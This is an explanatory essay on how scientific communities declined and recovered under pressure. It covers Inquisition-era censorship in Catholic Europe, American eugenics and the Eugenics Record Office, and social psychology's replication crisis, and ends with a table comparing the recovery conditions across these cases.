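Cabello collected biographies of scientists from Wikidata, a database that draws on national biographical dictionaries and encyclopedias. The definition of a scientist is broad and includes philosophers, historians and astrologers. Each person counts once for the city of birth and once for the city of death, and Cabello divides the totals by city population. In simplified form, the main comparison for a city *c* is:

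growth in scientists per head(*c*) = *α* × control(*c*) + other factors(*c*) + error

The left side is the change in the logarithm of scientists per head between people born in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and people born in the seventeenth. The control term is 1 if the city had a Catholic ruler around 1600 and 0 if it did not. The other factors include distance from the Atlantic, early printing, population growth and language. Across 649 cities *α* is −0.59, which means that Catholic cities had about 45 percent fewer scientists per head than if they had kept pace with Protestant ones. The gap is slightly larger near the religious border. Among neighbouring Catholic cities, those with an inquisitorial tribunal did about 30 percent worse than those without.

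The timing of the gap is stronger evidence than its size that religious policy mattered. In Germany, Catholic and Protestant cities began to diverge after 1521, when the emperor banned Luther's works and a few states, such as Bavaria, enforced the ban. Spain fell behind after the laws of 1558–1559. France followed much the same path as Spain until 1598, when the king granted Protestants toleration, and then pulled ahead. A general economic or cultural trend in favour of the north could hardly have started at such different dates, each time just after a change in religious policy.

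The Low Countries come closest to an experiment. Protestantism had spread throughout the Dutch-speaking region, and the revolt against Spain in 1566 started in the south. Spain reconquered the south because its troops arrived from Italy and the north had better natural defences. More sixteenth-century scientists were born in Antwerp than in any other city in the region, but the city produced few in the seventeenth century, while the Dutch cities across the new border flourished. The comparison is imperfect because many educated people left Antwerp for the north, and any scientists among their children would count as northern births.

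Cabello links the decline to the whole set of measures, which cut scholars off from foreign colleagues and put universities under closer religious supervision, rather than to the Inquisition alone. Belgium had no equivalent of the Spanish Inquisition, yet its science declined about as much as Spain's. The Spanish Inquisition also carried out most of its executions before 1510, without any visible harm to science.

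### Fear and the shortage of teachers in Italy

Simply comparing Italy with the rest of Europe can mislead, because scientists who fled Italy raised the numbers elsewhere. Niccolò Buccella, a surgeon who dissected corpses with students in Padua, escaped after a threat of arrest in 1571 and became the Polish king's doctor. His move left Italy with one fewer scientist, Poland with one more, and his Italian students without a teacher.

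Dewitte and colleagues therefore modelled individuals' choices. In their model, a talented person first decides whether to go into science and later whether to stay or move abroad. A scientist's skill depends on the share of scientists among the previous generation's notable people in the same place, because young people learned science from a master. They fitted the model to 11,669 notable people born between 1454 and 1618. They estimated that without the Roman Inquisition, about 16 percent of notable Italians would have gone into science, the same share as before the 1540s, rather than the roughly 12 percent who did.

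Fear of the Inquisition explains part of the difference. Its presence in a state made a scientist about 11 percentage points less likely to stay or move there. Because emigrating was hard, some people who expected to have to leave chose a safer career. Each scientist who left or never started also meant one fewer teacher for the next generation, so the loss could grow even if fear did not increase. German departments that lost their best scientists in the 1930s declined in a similar way.

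The revised *Science under Inquisition* (Dewitte, Drago and colleagues, 2023) lowers both shares for Italy, to 13.9 percent without the Inquisition and 10.6 percent with it. It also drops an earlier finding that the Inquisition had made science less respectable. The levels therefore depend on the model's details, but both versions estimate that Italy lost about a quarter of its scientists. The revised model also suggests that without the Inquisition, the share of scientists in the rest of Europe would have been 12.2 percent instead of 11.3 percent. Other countries took in the refugees but missed out on a larger number of Italians who, without the Inquisition, would have become scientists and moved abroad.

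Cabello disagrees about how the decline happened. In Cabello's data, few scientists crossed the religious border, and Catholic universities went on appointing scientists at about the same rate as Protestant ones, but their appointees published less and became less well known. The two studies count different people, which may explain some of the disagreement. A university has a chair of medicine to fill even when the most talented people go elsewhere, so appointments can hold steady as the quality of candidates falls.

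*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) suggests that many Italian scholars changed what they worked on under censorship. In a working-paper version, Blasutto and de la Croix estimated that censorship reduced the average scholar's output, measured as the logarithm of publications, by 34 percent. About half of this reduction came from talented people moving into work that the censors found acceptable.

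### Spain after 1559

*The Cost of Orthodoxy* (Cox and Figueroa, 2024) counts the books printed in eight regions of Europe in each decade from 1470 to 1700. Books on science, medicine, mathematics and agriculture made up 4.8 percent of the total on average, but their share was 3.2 percentage points lower in regions and decades with an active Inquisition. The share of literary works hardly changed.

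They also used a national biographical dictionary to record, for each year, whether each of 411 Spanish authors had a close teacher or student, worked with a collaborator or belonged to an intellectual circle. The share of authors with such contacts had been rising for sixty years, but it fell by about half in 1559 and kept declining. Among authors who attended a Spanish university, 9.3 percent of those who came of age before 1559 had also visited a foreign one, compared with 1.6 percent of those who came of age later.

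Authors also moved from universities to convents and religious colleges. Of those who trained only at universities, 21.2 percent went into scientific or technical careers, compared with 3.3 percent of those who trained only at religious institutions.

Not all of these changes date from 1559. The break in university attendance comes around 1553, a few years too early, and the break in scientific careers around 1591. The delay in careers is easy to explain, because people who had already chosen a profession mostly stayed in it. A bigger weakness is that the study has no matching record of authors' contacts in other countries, so it cannot rule out that scholars were becoming more isolated across Europe.

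### The case against blaming the Inquisition

Much of the popular picture of the Inquisition comes from the Black Legend, a body of Protestant and anti-Spanish propaganda. Romeiras (2020), in *The Inquisition and the censorship of science in early modern Europe*, stresses that this propaganda influenced the idea that a monolithic Inquisition ruined science. Inquisitors tried few scientists and usually punished them mildly, and even Galileo's sentence was house arrest. The economists accept all this, but their argument does not depend on the number of trials, because a few well-known punishments can change the behaviour of people who are never accused, especially when the rules are vague.

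Revisionist historians also argue that the authorities could not enforce their bans. *Scholar says censorship was constant struggle during Spanish Inquisition*, from the University of Kansas, summarizes work by Patricia Manning, a scholar of Spanish literature. Bookshop inspectors lacked copies of the bulky Index, and border guards who could not read French let in smuggled copies of Voltaire. No new Spanish Index appeared between 1640 and 1707, which Manning takes as a sign that the bureaucracy was no longer working well.

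The quantitative studies partly address this objection. In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) catalogued the books that the Church censored and found that the bans reduced the printing of forbidden authors and the spread of knowledge. The ban on foreign study also largely worked. Voltaire wrote in the eighteenth century, when Catholic science was already recovering, so the smuggling of his books is consistent with stricter enforcement earlier. But if enforcement weakened after 1650, as Manning believes, it is less clear why science stayed depressed until about 1700. The shortage of teachers could explain the delay, though nobody has shown that it does for Spain.

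Revisionists also cite Spain's Golden Age of literature and painting, which lasted from 1492 to 1657, all of it under the Inquisition. Cox and Figueroa reply that the arts depended less than the sciences did on foreign universities and on people from families of Jewish descent, who were unusually common among scientists. Writers and artists also benefited from the many talented people who moved to Madrid after it became the capital in 1561. This explanation fits the book data, in which science declined and literature did not.

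The Jesuits, a Catholic order that ran schools across Europe, taught mathematics and astronomy and exchanged findings through a large international network. Heilbron describes lively Italian work in astronomy and history between 1650 and 1750, some of it in Rome under papal patronage. Cabello finds that Jesuits were much less likely than other scientists to become famous, but concedes that working collectively may have made individual Jesuits less visible. The counts therefore show that Catholic science produced fewer famous people, but they do not measure how much ordinary good work it produced.

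Trade and war also moved northward in these years, which could also explain the decline of science. The evidence against this explanation is stronger, at least for Spain and Belgium. Spain's long economic decline began around 1650, almost a century after its science began to decline. Belgium's economy recovered vigorously during a truce with the Dutch from 1609 to 1621, while its science collapsed. For Italy, Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that economic trouble reduced scholars' output by 9 percent, about a quarter of the effect of censorship.

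Archival work may still change this account. Leitão (2020), in *Inquisition and science*, judged that research on the subject was at an early stage and noted that no useful general book existed. Economists have measured the decline more precisely than historians have so far described what inquisitors did with scientific books.

### What counts of famous people miss

Most of these studies count people whom later writers thought worth a biography. If biographers in Protestant countries overlooked Catholics, the counts would show a decline that never happened. Fame also depends on which ideas were later accepted, so an able physician who refined Galen's theories is less likely to have an entry today than one who helped replace them.

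Comparisons within the Catholic world avoid much of this problem. Prejudice against Catholics could not explain why Italian cities with tribunals fell behind their Catholic neighbours, or why Spain's numbers dropped suddenly after 1559. Cabello also found similar trends in several older biographical dictionaries.

Dewitte and colleagues count architects and surgeons as scientists, though their results hold when they change the list. Their source was also incomplete when they used it, covering only names beginning with A to P. Cox and Figueroa can count a friendship between two scholars only if a biographer recorded it, and people who feared the Inquisition had reason to keep some friendships quiet. Some of the contact that seems to have been lost may therefore have continued unrecorded.

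### Why recovery took so long

Cabello dates the start of the Catholic recovery to about 1700, when religious control began to relax. Italian rulers abolished most of the tribunals during the eighteenth century, and the Spanish Inquisition became much less active. The number of scientists per head rose quickly, especially in Catholic Germany. But cities that had been under Catholic control still had about 58 percent fewer scientists per head among people born in the eighteenth century, and 38 percent fewer among people born in the nineteenth.

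In Spain the recovery stopped around 1790. After the French Revolution the government revived the Inquisition and its old censorship laws to keep out revolutionary ideas, and the number of scientists fell. Growth resumed only after the Inquisition was finally abolished in 1834, and stalled again under the conservative governments of 1874–1931 and under Franco. Belgium and Austria had recovered at the same pace as Spain until 1790 but did not suffer the same collapse. Spain was also invaded by France and lost most of its empire in these decades, which must explain some of the decline. But cities with tribunals declined most while the Inquisition was active and grew fastest while it was not, and neither war nor the loss of empire easily explains that pattern.

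Much of the long delay therefore came from continued pressure rather than slow recovery. Soviet geneticists could rebuild once a single patron had fallen, but the Inquisition did not depend on any one pope or king. It had its own officials, courts and records, and the Church kept an Index until 1966. Even when the Spanish Inquisition was nearly dormant, its laws remained, so a frightened government could start enforcing them again at once.

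Control of education deepened the damage. Universities usually helped a city produce scientists, but in Cabello's data this advantage almost disappears for Catholic universities. The authorities watched universities closely because Protestant ideas might spread there, and the Church already had a large part in running them. A field can recover from a ban if its teachers keep training students privately or abroad. But Spain closed off most foreign study, and private circles became rarer after 1559.

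Catholic scholars could not easily find refuge in a neighbouring Catholic country either. Around 1600 the Spanish crown ruled nearly 45 percent of western Europe's urban population, and its territories included Portugal, Milan, southern Italy and Belgium. The Roman Inquisition covered most of the rest of Italy. Cabello finds larger declines in cities under Spanish rule than in other Catholic cities.

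Some of the harm may have outlasted the pressure. Drelichman, Vidal and Voth (2022) compared places in Spain by how active the Inquisition had been there. The University of Sydney's *The effects of the Spanish Inquisition linger to this day* (2021) reports that, other things equal, the share of people receiving higher education today is 5.6 percent lower in places with medium exposure than in places with none. Trust in other people is also slightly lower where inquisitors were more active. Cabello warns that nobody can be sure the Inquisition caused this difference in trust without a record of trust for the centuries in between. The southern European cities that once had tribunals again lead their own countries in science, although the gap between countries remains.

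### Why the loss did not spread to all of Europe

Protestant leaders also tried to suppress dissent. Calvinists in Geneva burned the physician Miguel Servetus in 1553, and fully Calvinist cities produced fewer scientists than more mixed Protestant ones. But Lutherans and Calvinists disagreed and had no common authority to enforce a ban. When Prussia expelled the philosopher Christian Wolff in 1723, he took a post at Marburg, in another German state.

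Political division helped other thinkers escape in the same way. In *Divided into progress!*, Cabello (2026) measured how many states shared the area around each European city between 1100 and 1900. Cities in more divided regions lost fewer intellectuals and artists, relative to population, during religious conflicts and gained more in peaceful times. Persecuted people could move a short distance to safety, and rival rulers founded universities to train their own officials and gain prestige. Religious variety did not have this effect by itself. Poland and Ottoman-ruled Hungary took in many dissenters but had few universities and academies where they could work.

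By the seventeenth century, printers in the Netherlands, Germany and Britain produced a disproportionately large share of international scientific literature. Galileo's last major work appeared in the Dutch city of Leiden in 1638, while he was under house arrest near Florence. Smugglers and holders of reading licences brought some foreign books into Catholic countries, so readers there often learned of new ideas late but were rarely cut off from them completely.

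Political division protected scholars only if the states had different censors. Italy had many rulers, but nearly all of them admitted the Roman Inquisition, so moving from Florence to Milan gave a scholar little protection. Cabello and the economic historian Joel Mokyr both think a more complete Spanish victory would have held back science across Europe. Their claim can't be tested, but such a victory was plausible. Spanish armies were close to reconquering the northern Netherlands when the king sent them to fight in France around 1590, which gave the Dutch time to fortify their border.

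## Two fields that went wrong without state coercion: American eugenics and social psychology

Nobody forced American geneticists to support eugenics, the programme of improving human heredity by controlling who has children. Its critics broke no law, and the best known of them kept their university chairs. Social psychologists were just as free in the 1990s and 2000s, when they published many findings that other laboratories later failed to reproduce. A research community can therefore become corrupt without state coercion. Researchers in both fields eventually exposed the errors, but more than half the American states had already written eugenics into law.

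### The Eugenics Record Office

Charles Davenport, a biologist and member of the National Academy of Sciences, founded the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor in 1910. He already ran a heredity research station there, funded by the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private science foundation. Mary Harriman, a railroad magnate's widow, supported the office until January 1918, when she gave it to the Carnegie Institution with an endowment of $500,000, according to DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*. John D. Rockefeller and John H. Kellogg also gave money.

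The office mainly collected family histories. *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)* reports that the office trained 258 field workers between 1910 and 1924, many of them women with few other scientific careers open to them. They went to asylums, orphanages and poor families and recorded people's traits using a list in Davenport's *Trait Book*. Families who were proud of their ancestors sent in questionnaires about themselves. According to Diwan's *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory e o Eugenics Record Office (1890-1939)* (2022), the office had about 1.5 million index cards in a fireproof vault by 1938.

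Davenport wanted to show that human traits follow the rules Gregor Mendel had found in peas. A child receives one copy of each gene from each parent. A recessive trait appears only in someone with two copies of the variant that causes it, so two unaffected parents can have an affected child if each carries one copy. Albinism is inherited this way, and the office's records led to an early Mendelian study of it. Davenport claimed that "feeblemindedness" was too, though doctors and officials used that word for anything from severe intellectual disability to a lack of schooling.

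In 1913 David Heron, who worked at Karl Pearson's eugenics laboratory in London, described how American researchers had reached this result. When two apparently normal parents had a child whom the researchers classed as feebleminded, they assumed that each parent carried one copy of the gene. They then searched the family's history for relatives whom they could also call feebleminded, often on thin descriptions. They were using the theory to classify the people whose cases were supposed to test it. Heron also found that some ratios reported as Mendelian did not fit Mendel's rules. He and Pearson believed in eugenics and feared that careless work would discredit it. Their laboratory also distrusted Mendelian genetics, which may have sharpened the criticism, but Allen (2011), in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, considers the faults obvious to anyone who looked critically.

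Much of the information was gossip. One field worker described William Dack, who had died almost fifty years earlier, as a "peculiar, silly old fellow" because elderly neighbours remembered him that way. Even accurate records could not have separated heredity from upbringing, since families share homes and meals as well as genes. Davenport published pedigrees purporting to show that pellagra, a vitamin deficiency, was inherited. In 1919 he attributed the careers of naval families to a gene for love of the sea.

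The office's best-known statistics had a different fault. In 1921 its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, asked prisons for the nationalities of their inmates and calculated a score for each nationality:

score = share of prisoners in 1921 ÷ share of the population in 1910

Laughlin took a score above 1 as a sign of an inherited tendency to crime, and southern and eastern Europeans scored well above 1. But the scores relied on population figures from 1910, and these groups had grown since then. Suppose a nationality made up 2 percent of the population in 1910 and 3 percent in 1921. If its members went to prison at exactly the average rate, they would be 3 percent of prisoners and would score 1.5. Joseph Gilman, a business professor in Pittsburgh, pointed this out in 1924. He also noted that immigrants included more young men than the general population did, and that prisons in the north-east,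 where most immigrants lived, had replied to Laughlin more often than prisons elsewhere. Laughlin had written in 1923 that he used the 1910 census on purpose, because newcomers take time to get arrested. Some delay is plausible, but it does not account for the surplus of young men or the uneven replies.

### Immigration quotas and *Buck v. Bell*

The House immigration committee made Laughlin its expert on eugenics. Congress already wanted to restrict immigration and had passed a first quota law in 1921. Laughlin's figures provided a scientific justification and helped direct the restrictions at particular nationalities. The Immigration Act of 1924 limited each nationality's yearly immigration to 2 percent of the number living in the country in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived.

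Geneticists hardly took part in the debate. The committee's chairman, Albert Johnson, received thousands of letters while the bill was pending, none of them from a geneticist. Herbert Jennings of Johns Hopkins University, the only geneticist to testify, shared an afternoon with five other speakers and had only a few minutes before the committee told him to send a written report. He had reworked Laughlin's figures and found that European immigrants with the mix of nationalities of 1890 would fill almost exactly as many places in prisons and asylums as those with the mix of 1910, so the quotas would achieve almost nothing by Laughlin's own measure. The biologist Raymond Pearl had warned Jennings in November 1923 that congressmen thought Laughlin's circle was the only group with any scientific knowledge of immigration. They had little reason to doubt it, because no other group of scientists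 had approached them.

Sterilization laws predated the office. Indiana passed the first in 1907, and courts struck down several of the early ones. In 1922 Laughlin published a model law he had designed to survive court challenges. *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America* notes that Virginia's 1924 act followed it closely.

Virginia officials then arranged a lawsuit to confirm that their law was constitutional, choosing Carrie Buck as the person to be sterilized. Her foster family had handed her over to the state when she became pregnant at seventeen. She later said that a relative of theirs had raped her. Laughlin, who had never met her, stated in writing that her feeblemindedness was hereditary. Arthur Estabrook, a field worker from the Eugenics Record Office, examined Buck, her mother and her seven-month-old daughter and testified that the family fitted the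 laws of heredity. The daughter later made her school's honour roll. A trial should expose weak evidence, but this one could not, because both lawyers wanted the same result. Buck's lawyer was a former director of the institution that wanted to sterilize her and a close friend of the opposing lawyer. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", and the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one.

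### The critics and the Carnegie review

Many geneticists doubted eugenic research long before they said so publicly. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who had shown with fruit flies that chromosomes carry genes, resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because it was claiming more than it could justify, but he explained this only in a private letter to Davenport. The anthropologist Franz Boas complained in print in 1916 that eugenicists had made "nature not nurture" a dogma. Allen thinks that because geneticists kept their doubts private, the public got the impression that their whole field approved.

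The immigration debate changed this. In 1925 Morgan wrote that nobody could claim a single gene for feeblemindedness without first defining the condition. Pearl, once an enthusiast, wrote in 1927 that orthodox eugenicists contradicted the best-established facts of genetics. In 1930 Carl Brigham, a psychologist whose work on army intelligence tests had supported the idea of Nordic superiority, called his own study "without foundation". Critics had raised many of the scientific objections by 1916, so the racial propaganda and its success in Congress seem to have moved most geneticists to speak.

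Mathematics supplied a further objection, which held even if eugenicists were right about heredity. Suppose a recessive gene variant makes up a fraction *q* of all copies of a gene, and the state sterilizes every affected person before they have children. After *n* generations the fraction falls to

*q*ₙ = *q* / (1 + *nq*)

If one person in 10,000 is affected, *q* is 0.01, and halving the number of affected people takes about 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The decline is slow because nearly all copies of a rare variant are in healthy carriers, whom nobody would sterilize. For a condition that affects one person in 100, halving takes about four generations, still far from the quick cure eugenicists had promised.

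The Carnegie Institution had early reasons to doubt the work at Cold Spring Harbor. In 1923 its president, John Merriam, asked Morgan, Pearl and others about it, and they called most of it second- or third-rate. Around 1930 a visiting committee criticized the office's records as subjective. Yet the institution still wrote in its report for 1934 that the office had "led the way" to the recent growth of human genetics (Carnegie Institution of Washington, 1934).

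Davenport retired that year, and in 1935 the institution brought in another outside committee. It found that the office had gathered a vast amount of material and hardly used it. Allen's *Flaws in Eugenics Research* quotes the committee's finding that only close friends could judge some of the traits, such as "sense of humor" and "holding a grudge". Even records of hair form and eye colour were nearly worthless if an untrained observer had made them. L. C. Dunn, a Columbia geneticist on the committee, was kinder to the archive. In a letter to Merriam that July, he called it the only unique part of the office and pioneering work for its time. Dunn had just visited Germany, where he had seen the results of a government turning unproven genetics into law, and he urged that American research bodies stay free of fixed programmes.

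The institution renamed the office the Genetics Record Office in July 1939 and closed it on 31 December, twenty-six years after Heron's critique. It is unclear how much the scientific criticism contributed to the closure, because Laughlin was also ill and had embarrassed American geneticists by accepting an honorary degree from Nazi-controlled Heidelberg in 1936. Still, the review gave the funder an assessment from people who did not depend on Davenport. Readers of *Eugenical News*, which Laughlin edited, would hardly have known that critics existed.

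Even legitimate research on human genetics nearly stopped in the United States during the 1930s, partly because geneticists had come to suspect anyone who did it of political motives.

### Sterilization after the science had changed

States sterilized an average of more than 2,200 people a year during the 1930s, the decade when leading geneticists publicly rejected the case for it. *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* puts the total at almost 70,000. In North Carolina, a state eugenics board created in 1933 approved most of its roughly 7,600 operations after 1945 and continued until 1974. In 1964, 99 percent of the people sterilized there were women. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage girl whom the state hospital sterilized after she reported in 1928 that a family member had repeatedly raped her. Forty-five years later, a boy at another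 Utah institution learned he was on the list for the operation. He objected because he wanted children, but came to believe he could not prevent it.

The laws outlived the science because nobody who applied them had to check whether the science still held. *Buck v. Bell* let a state sterilize people if it followed a proper procedure, so officials could satisfy the courts by holding hearings and filling in forms. Sterilization also saved institutions money, because they could discharge sterilized patients instead of keeping them, and this remained true whatever geneticists came to believe about feeblemindedness.

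The Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider *Buck v. Bell* in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma wanted to sterilize Jack Skinner, who had convictions for stealing chickens and armed robbery. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that nobody had shown criminal tendencies to be generally inheritable. But the majority struck down the law for unequal treatment, because it covered thieves and exempted embezzlers. States could therefore go on sterilizing people in mental institutions, and the court has never overturned *Buck*. The national-origins system for immigration lasted until 1965.

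The attitudes behind the sterilization laws have in turn outlived them. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* cites an investigation that found at least 144 women sterilized without proper consent in California prisons between 2005 and 2012, after the state had outlawed the practice. One of the doctors defended the expense of the procedures by comparing it with the cost of welfare for the women's "unwanted children".

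### How honest researchers can publish a false finding

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. In practice, chance can produce significant results much more often than that.

Suppose that reading words about old age has no effect on students. A researcher gives such words to 20 students and neutral words to 20 others, then compares how fast they walk. The risk of a significant difference by luck is 5 percent. But the researcher has also recorded reaction time, mood, memory and grip strength. If the five measures are independent, the chance that at least one differs significantly is

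1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Suppose that 20 laboratories run this experiment. Four or five will find a significant difference, explain it after the fact and publish it. The rest will leave their results unpublished, because journals seldom print null results. Readers then see several successes and no failures. The small samples also make the false effect look big. With 20 people in each group, a difference is significant only if it reaches about 0.64 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. With 200 in each group, the threshold would be about 0.20.

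Researchers can take other liberties, such as testing more people when the first result falls short. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated four common ones together and got a false-positive rate of 61 percent. They also took such liberties with real data to get the impossible result that listening to a Beatles song made students a year and a half younger.

### The replication of 100 studies

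In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published the best-known test of the published record. They had repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals, mostly with larger samples and with advice from the original researchers. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a significant result, but only 36 percent of the repeats did, and the average effect was half as large. About a quarter of the social psychology findings held up, compared with half of those in cognitive psychology.

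Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and two colleagues argued in 2016 that the alarm was exaggerated because many of the replications had differed too much from the original studies. One study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and its replication asked Americans to imagine a honeymoon. Replications succeeded 60 percent of the time when the original researchers had endorsed the design, compared with 15 percent for the others. The objection was reasonable, but researchers may also withhold approval when they suspect that their finding is weak. In 2020 another project repeated ten of the disputed studies using plans that experts had reviewed in advance, and most of the effects were still close to zero.

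The philosopher Alexander Bird has suggested that the failures need not reflect bad practice. If a field tests 1,000 ideas of which only 100 are true, and detects 80 percent of the true ones, it will get 80 correct findings and, by chance, 45 false ones. More than a third of its discoveries would then be wrong even if everyone had behaved well. But such a field would get significant results in only about an eighth of its tests, while published psychology reported them in nearly all, so somebody must have been selecting results.

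### Behavioural priming

Priming is the idea that a cue people barely notice can change what they do. In a famous 1996 experiment, students who had worked with words about old age walked more slowly down a corridor. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it with automatic timers and found no effect, except when the experimenters expected slow walking. Daniel Kahneman had just written a bestselling book that presented such research as established, and he later admitted that he had put too much faith in small studies.

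Defenders of priming turned to meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues pooled 352 effects from 133 studies. They found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation and concluded that selective publication could not explain all of it. In 2022 Lukas Sotola reanalysed the same literature with a method called z-curve. It uses the strength of the published significant results to estimate *D*, the share of all tests, including unpublished ones, that came out significant. The lower *D* is, the more of the published findings could be flukes. With the usual 5 percent threshold, the largest possible share is

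(1/*D* − 1) × 0.05/0.95

Sotola estimated *D* at 5.9 percent, barely more than chance would produce if priming never worked. At that rate, up to 84 percent of the significant findings could be false. Sotola also estimated that only about 12 percent of the significant findings would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

These figures come from a 2026 post on Replication Index, a blog by Ulrich Schimmack, who helped develop z-curve and is a fierce critic of priming research. Schimmack also applied the method to a larger meta-analysis that Wenhao Dai, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues published in 2023, and estimated *D* at 25 percent, with a lower limit of 10 percent. He stresses the lower limit, at which nearly half the findings could be false. At the central estimate, only up to about 16 percent could be false, so some priming effects are probably real. Nobody can say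 which ones, because the studies all used different cues and procedures. Schimmack extracted the data with ChatGPT, which adds some uncertainty.

Albarracín argues that critics have generalized from failed replications of a few small, old studies to a whole literature. That is a fair point of logic, but the 2023 meta-analysis also reported that newer, preregistered studies had failed to show the effect. These deserve more weight than the older ones because nobody could choose the analysis after seeing the data.

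### The reforms and how well they have worked

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting data, so that readers can see what the researcher changed. In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal accepts the plan before anyone knows the results. More researchers now share their data and code. In large joint replications, dozens of laboratories run the same experiment. One, published in 2018, retested 28 findings on some 15,000 people and confirmed about half. The results varied little from place to place, which weakens the argument that failed replications had merely used the wrong kind of participants.

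Registered reports changed what journals print. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for doubtful ideas, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

The broadest recent evidence is Paul Bogdan's 2025 study of about 240,000 psychology papers. Over the decade after the crisis began, the share of significant results that only just passed the threshold for significance fell from roughly a third to roughly a quarter, largely because samples grew. This suggests that ordinary practice improved, not only among enthusiasts for reform, but it does not directly show that more of the findings are true. In 2024 a journal retracted a 2023 paper that had seemed to show this, because the team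 had misdescribed what it had planned and preregistered. In that paper, four laboratories using the new methods had reported that 86 percent of their replications succeeded.

The reforms could also have a drawback. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that when researchers share data, code and methods, their studies confirm each other more easily but become less independent. A mistake in a dataset that everyone uses will survive any number of successful repeats. Their argument is mostly theoretical, but it is a good reason to repeat important findings with new data and different methods.

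### How the two corrections compare

In both fields, people noticed the fault decades before anyone acted on it. Heron described the circular reasoning in eugenics in 1913. In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling found that, among the psychology papers he examined that used significance tests, 97 percent had positive results, and he warned that journals might be full of flukes. The 2015 project found the same percentage among the original studies it repeated. Knowing about the problem was therefore not enough to change either field. Eugenic research lost its main centre when a funder asked outsiders to judge it. Psychology changed after hundreds of researchers organized their own tests online and found journals willing to publish them.

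Psychologists had a better way to check published findings than critics of eugenics did. Few psychologists shared their data in the early 2000s, and in one 2006 study 73 percent of authors who were asked for their data did not provide it. But anyone with a corridor and some students could test the walking experiment independently by repeating it. Nobody could repeat the study of the Dack family, so critics of eugenics had to work from published tables, as Gilman and Jennings did, or wait for the Carnegie Institution to let them see the cards.

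The leading critics of eugenics risked little by speaking out. Morgan and Jennings held secure posts and seem to have stayed silent for so long out of courtesy and preoccupation with their own experiments. Young psychologists had more to lose, because they needed new findings to get jobs and many journal editors did not want replications. For that reason, the journal that had published evidence for precognition declined to consider a failed replication in 2011. Some senior psychologists also resented the critics, and one former president of a major association wrote of "methodological terrorism" in 2016. Researchers who built careers on priming still publish on it, and a field can sustain such work for a long time by hiring people who share its members' beliefs.

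No law depended on priming research, such as the study of how fast students walked down a corridor, so psychologists could drop priming from their lectures as soon as they stopped believing in it. Eugenics had been written into law, and Virginia did not repeal its sterilization statute until 1974, thirty-five years after the Eugenics Record Office closed.

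## What separated recovery from lasting loss

Psychologists had visibly improved their methods about ten years after their crisis began, while German departments that lost their best scientists in the 1930s were still behind in 1980. The table compares conditions that might explain such differences. Recovery time is counted from the end of the pressure, except in eugenics and psychology, where there was no ban to lift. For those two, it is counted from when researchers began to act on the fault.

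| Case | Source of pressure | Duration | Independent test | Refuge | Outside community | Surviving people and records | Control over appointments | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Party support for Lysenko | About 30 years, 16 of them under a ban | Harvests, but Lysenko's followers reported them | Physics institutes; Novosibirsk from 1957 | Western genetics | Many geneticists and the seed collection, but not the laboratory strains | Lysenko's followers | A few years for research and teaching; about 20 for open discussion |
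| Soviet physics and cybernetics | Philosophers, journalists and academic rivals | 3 to 5 years | Nuclear weapons; working computers | Academy and army institutes | Western science | Nearly everyone | Mostly the scientists | About 2 years, with little to restore |
| Polish genetics | Doctrine imported from Moscow | 7 years | No decisive one | A research post for Gajewski | Western genetics | Most researchers | The authorities | 2 years to the first department |
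| East German genetics | The same doctrine, without a monopoly | From about 1950, with no clear end | Stubbe's grafting experiments | Gatersleben | Western genetics | Most researchers, but few teachers | Stubbe at his institute, the ministry elsewhere | Research hardly interrupted; teaching slower |
| Chinese genetics | Doctrine imported from Moscow | About 6 years, then 10 of Cultural Revolution | No decisive one | Little evidence of any | Western genetics | A few people trained abroad | The party | Nearly 10 years, then a second loss |
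| The "German physics" doctrine | Physicists with Nazi support | About 9 years | Laboratory experiments | Most physics departments | Physics abroad | Nearly all the physicists still in post | Its supporters, in a few places such as Munich | Over before the regime fell, except in Munich |
| German departments that lost staff | State dismissals | 12 years | Not relevant, since no doctrine was at stake | None for the dismissed | Universities abroad | Most of the dismissed, but few returned | The weakened departments | Incomplete after 35 years |
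| Science in Italy and Spain | Church courts and censors | 150 years or more | Telescopes and experiments, which were risky to discuss | Jesuit schools, within limits | Protestant Europe | Fewer teachers | Universities under Church supervision | More than a century |
| American eugenics | Private funders and racial politics | About 30 years | Few, since the office held the records | Not needed | Critics in Britain | Everyone | The office's director and funder | About 15 years for the science; decades more for the laws |
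| Social psychology | Careers and journals that rewarded new findings | Decades | Repeat experiments | Not needed | Statisticians | Everyone, though few shared their data | Senior psychologists | Clear improvement in about 10 years |

### Necessary and helpful conditions

Every community that recovered quickly had trained people ready to take posts once the pressure ended. Wacław Gajewski could open a genetics department in Warsaw within two years because he had never stopped doing research. This evidence suggests that a quick recovery needs such people, but their survival alone is not enough. Most of the mathematicians Göttingen lost were alive in 1945, but few came back.

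Recovery also seems to require an end to the pressure or protection from it, though this was not enough for the German departments that had lost staff.

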